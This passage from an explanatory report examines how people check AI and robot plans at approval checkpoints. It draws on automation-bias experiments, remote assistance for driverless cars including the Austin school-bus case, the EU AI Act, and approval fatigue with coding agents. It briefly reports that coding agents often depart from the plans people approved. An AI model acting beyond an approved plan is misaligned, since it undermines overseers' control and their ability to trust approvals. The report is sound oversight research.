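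Participants gave the model's answer an average 53% chance of being right before the conversation and 81% afterwards. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% if they had copied the model.

The questions the model got wrong matter most for a checkpoint. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of those 192 questions, a catch rate of about 38%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself or worked out the answer from several questions. The published averages imply that people also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6.

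Deciding first may work better when people check a robot's list than it did in this experiment. The participants' first answers were right only 55% of the time, so they had little reason to keep them, while most people know which drink they want thrown away. The experiment also had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show how much deciding first helped.

### When checking makes people surer of a mistake

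More time to check doesn't necessarily help either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

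Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people may have become surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Something similar could happen at a checkpoint. Suppose a robot's plan describes an empty can next to a brush, but the can is full. A person who looks at the table will see a can and a brush and may feel that they have checked the plan, even though they would have to pick up the can to catch the error.

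Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main groups, and two of them outscored all 106 participants who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that an AI's answer can add little to what a careful person finds alone.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

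An explanation is most likely to reduce over-reliance if checking it takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch. RoboLeader made its suggestions easier to check by giving reasons that identified which hazard to look up. In the first of the two experiments, people accepted far fewer bad suggestions when they were given these reasons.

Guidance that gives people more work may not make them more accurate. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers also received questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of these questions would help. Freelancers who received the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, and in the first wave of participants the questions were associated with slightly worse results.

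At a robot's checkpoint, a small photograph beside each entry on the list could serve as an easily checked explanation. A person could see at a glance that "can" refers to the full can. For a planned movement, the headset display that Rosen and colleagues tested served a similar purpose, and people judged collisions better with it than with an ordinary monitor. Neither display would reveal a can that the camera missed.

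Another approach is to give people reasons to disagree with the model. In the experiment with 192 people, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. They were also right more often on the questions that the model got wrong, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

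A robot could do the same for an unusual entry by showing one reason to throw the drill away and one reason to keep it, though none of the robot experiments described earlier tested this. Showing reasons for every entry would add a lot of reading to a two-second check.

### Planting errors on purpose

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so designers could add some deliberately. The robot would occasionally show a wrong list, then say so after the person had approved or rejected it. The software would have to prevent the robot from ever acting on a planted list.

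Skitka's experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that people check more carefully when they expect errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions also followed fewer of them, but that correlation doesn't prove that expecting errors made them careful. In many of the experiments on vehicles and software agents, researchers planted errors to measure people's attention, but no comparison group worked without planted errors.

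The amount of extra checking depends on how rare real errors are. If 1% of 1,000 lists are wrong, raising the share of wrong lists to 10% takes 100 planted ones, which would add a little over eight minutes of checking at five seconds each. A factory might accept that, but a householder who stops the robot from recycling a drill and then learns it was a test might switch the feature off. Planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. If every planted error were an absurd extra object, people would learn to look for absurd objects and still overlook a missing can.

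Unlike the other remedies, planting errors produces a running estimate of the share of errors each person catches. An employer could use that estimate to check whether any other remedy is working.

### Responsibility and training

Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their decisions did not measurably change their behaviour in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Recording who approved each robot plan might therefore not prevent accidents, though it would help to assign blame afterwards. The robot experiments described earlier did not test this remedy.

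Training has worked better, but only for one of the two errors. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students did the flying task, alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group also learned that they must check, and was taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
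|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Explanation of both errors, and you must check | 2.59 |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third, but people still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The plain order to check made no significant difference, and none of the training reduced omissions. This fits how the two errors arise, because people can check an instruction they are given, but nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

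The experiment also tested two simpler remedies, and neither affected either error. One displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The other added a second person, who shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. A line at the bottom of a robot's screen that reads "please check this list" is similar to the "Verify" prompt, so designers have little reason to expect it to help much.

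Training for a robot's checkpoint could give people a few lists with errors, including missing objects, and then show them what they overlooked. All of RoboLeader's participants had long training, so the experiments can't show whether it helped them catch errors. Skitka's participants did the task right after training, so it is also unclear how long the benefit would last.

### Asking for approval less often

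People may start approving every request if a robot asks them about everything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described much the same habit of skimming coding plans.

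Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans, 100 of them serious because they involve something nobody can undo, and 5% of each kind are wrong. If a person checks all 1,000 plans and catches half of the errors, they will catch 25, including two or three of the five serious ones. If the robot asks only about the 100 serious plans and the person, being less tired, catches 80% of the errors in them, they will catch four. With these invented catch rates, the person would catch one or two more serious errors but miss 22 or 23 minor ones that they would have caught by checking every plan.

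The main weakness of this idea is that the robot has to know which plans are serious. If it has mistaken a full can for an empty one, it will classify emptying the can as harmless and won't ask. A safer rule would base the decision on the type of action, so that the robot always asked before tipping a can over a sink, whatever it believed about the contents.

Asking less often also gives people less practice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when a system rarely needs intervention, people lose the ability to step in effectively. The scheduling experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested when to ask, but it used software agents rather than robots and measured time and preference. Neither it nor the robot studies described earlier tested whether fewer requests lead people to catch a larger share of errors.

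### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

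This rule will cover only some robots. A system can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is used in a listed area such as education or asylum. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties don't apply to people who use a robot privately at home, so they would depend on what the manufacturer had built in.

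Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Amendments in 2026 changed the timetable, so manufacturers can no longer rely on those dates to know when they must comply.

Awareness alone may do little to reduce over-reliance. Skitka's students knew that the aid made mistakes and overestimated how many, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The pilots knew that one alert was not enough to diagnose a fire. Of these remedies, explaining both errors is the closest to what Article 14 describes, and it left omissions as common as before.

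Another reason for doubt, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness and the working environment, which the organisation using the system controls and the provider does not. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the rule as a duty to print a warning, and argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that reduce the bias. Such measures can go too far, because an overseer who distrusts everything will also reject good plans.

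Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One wrong approval can't prove automation bias, because a careful person sometimes misses an error too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine how quickly people made their decisions. A record of how many planted errors each operator caught at a robot's checkpoint would be more direct evidence, but a manufacturer or employer would have to start keeping it before anything went wrong.

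## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments, people checked plans for two hours at most. Someone who does this for a living might answer hundreds of requests a week, nearly all of them routine. For physical machines, the closest job is remote assistance for driverless cars, in which a car sends a question or a proposed path to a person in an office. Coding agents leave larger records of what people approve, though a bad approval damages files rather than physical objects. Records from remote assistance and coding agents do not yet show the share of errors that people catch.

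### How a driverless car asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. The replies from Aurora (2026) and the six others describe much the same procedure. The software drives the car and, when a situation is ambiguous, sends a request to a person. It then decides whether to act on the person's answer. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

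Motional's letter describes the process closest to a checkpoint. If a car meets unusual traffic controls while picking up a passenger, it stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan with some context. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked area. May Mobility's assistants approve or suggest manoeuvres that may go beyond what the company has cleared its cars to do alone. At Zoox, the assistant's screen shows what the car has detected and what it plans to do.

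Waymo's cars sometimes send a human assistant a question without a proposed answer. This removes one cause of automation bias, because the assistant has no suggestion to approve without checking. But the question covers only one point, so the assistant may have no reason to look at the rest of the scene.

A car's request for help is a checkpoint only if the car waits for the reply. According to Waymo's letter, the car keeps working on the problem after it sends a request, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. That helps to explain how about 70 assistants on duty can serve a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants don't watch particular cars. Each answer takes seconds, and the next request may come from a different city. An assistant therefore hasn't seen what led up to a request, whereas a person checking a home robot usually knows how the objects on the table got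 there.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, documents one wrong answer, in an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

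The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied, but nobody crashed.

The car had correctly stopped, but it moved off after a person wrongly told it that the signals were not active. In the four-step account of how a check prevents an error, the last step is that the machine acts on the person's input. The car did so here, which made matters worse because the input was wrong.

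All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when the car can detect the danger itself, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. It is much harder for software to reject a wrong answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

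The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant said no. An outdated picture caused by a slow connection, which Markey's office asks about, seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its US centres at 150 milliseconds, and several cars had passed the bus between the Waymo's stop and the reply. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, misread the question or answered too fast, and each of these would need a different remedy.

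### Most of the bus incidents may have other causes

Some Waymo cars have passed school buses because of a software fault rather than a remote assistant's error. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces 12 citations to this fault and doesn't mention assistants. The software would stop a car for a bus, wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on. Waymo updated all the affected cars in November 2025, two months before the wrong answer in Austin.

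The update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents took place after the update. The regulator is still looking for the causes. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

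Nobody outside Waymo can work out how often assistants get such questions wrong. The company told Carrier Management (2026) that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, but only some of those encounters lead to a question. One wrong answer in 10,000 questions about buses would be an excellent record, while one in 20 would be a poor one. There may also have been wrong answers that never became public.

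### When too many cars ask at once

A check can also fail because nobody is free to carry it out. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant that they may cross. The cars wait for a reply to this kind of request.

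The first hours went smoothly. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service just before 6 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the slow replies. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to fetch or move the rest.

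Calculations of the burden of checking usually assume that requests arrive independently. In San Francisco, one event made hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at the same time. A warehouse could have the same problem if a new type of packaging made every robot on the floor uncertain. The supervisor would face a long queue of requests just when careful answers mattered most.

Waymo responded by adding a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars enough context to ask fewer questions. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also sets off an alert. Marking a whole area is probably the right fix for traffic lights, because the same answer applies at most junctions. But one person's decision about an area then replaces many separate checks, so a mistake would affect many cars.

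### What the companies measure and don't publish

Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote assistants step in. Waymo and May Mobility also treated details of incidents involving remote assistance as confidential. Motional said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss. None of the letters gives a rate of wrong answers.

Some self-driving vehicle companies must have data on how often their remote staff make the right decision, because they review that work. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, reviews a sample of their work, and withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. Tesla audits random requests to see whether its staff took the right action. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that could have gone better and turns them into training simulations. Scoring assistants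 on speed as well as correctness could push them towards quick approvals, and Waymo has not published how it weighs the two.

Motional reports that about 90% of remote interactions with its cars in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the cars had become better at going round them. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number fell. But they suggest that remote assistants now spend most of their time on other problems, which may be harder to judge.

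Approvals can also affect later journeys. Motional says that plans its assistants have reviewed can become training data for later software. That should help if the reviews are careful, but Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of poor oversight. If an assistant approved a bad path out of habit, the software might learn to propose that path more often. Neither source reports that this has happened.

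### Approval habits with coding agents

Approval figures are easier to find for coding agents. Felder and colleagues cite the deployment of HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a plan of which files to change before the agent writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of the plans that the system successfully generated.

One study followed people over time as they reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). As reviewers handled more pull requests from agents, they approved more and left fewer comments on individual lines. Approval fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could better agents or reviewers learning which changes needed no comment. The reviewers were also looking at finished code, so their task was closer to inspecting work afterward than to checking it before it begins.

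One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that an agent's constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

Skipping the code review after approving an agent's plan is risky. In interviews cited by Felder and colleagues, some experienced developers put less effort into reviewing the code because they assumed the agent would follow its approved plan. But in a study of 16,991 runs, coding agents frequently departed from the plans they were given.

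Serious requests can be hard to pick out from routine ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 355,942 actions in coding sessions, and 1,148 of them, about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A developer who had to approve every action would see roughly 309 others for each of these. Many such deletions are harmless, so dangerous requests would be rarer still.

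People do step in, however. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a separate analysis of 20,574 real sessions, in which most misunderstandings that were visibly resolved between developer and agent were resolved by the developer explicitly correcting the agent. Most of the misunderstandings wasted effort and reduced trust but did no damage. Such an analysis can find only problems that left a trace in the session, so it misses errors that neither the developer nor the agent detected.

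### How to read an approval rate

A reviewer who approves 82% of plans could be checking them very well or not at all. The table shows four invented cases in which a reviewer approves 820 of 1,000 plans.

| Case | Wrong plans | Wrong plans caught | Good plans rejected | Wrong plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer who catches half the errors | 180 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
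| Reviewer who rejects plans at random | 180 | 32 | 148 | 148 |
| Random rejection, but a better agent | 20 | 4 | 176 | 16 |

The reviewer in the last row doesn't read the plans but lets through far fewer errors than the reviewer who catches half of them, because the agent in that row makes fewer errors. Neither a low number of accidents nor a high approval rate is therefore enough to establish how carefully a reviewer checks.

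The approval rate becomes informative once somebody also knows what share of all the plans were wrong. People can't catch more errors than the number of plans they reject, so

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) ÷ share of plans that are wrong

If people approve 99% of a robot's plans and 5% of the plans are wrong, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. If only 0.5% are wrong, they might be catching all of them at the same approval rate. Similarly, a rise in approvals over several months is worrying if the share of wrong plans has stayed the same, but reassuring if that share has fallen just as fast.

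To estimate the share of wrong plans, a company could have a second person recheck a random sample of approvals and rejections, with more time and better evidence. A second person who sees only the same unclear image may repeat the first person's mistake. In Austin, better evidence could come from the bus's own cameras, which record vehicles that fail to stop. There was no accident in that case, so accident reports would not have revealed the mistake.

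A sample of rechecked approvals has to be large. If a second person rechecks 300 approvals and finds no errors, the true share of wrong approvals is probably below 1%. If the operators of a fleet of warehouse robots approve 5,000 grasps a day, almost 50 of those approvals could still be wrong.
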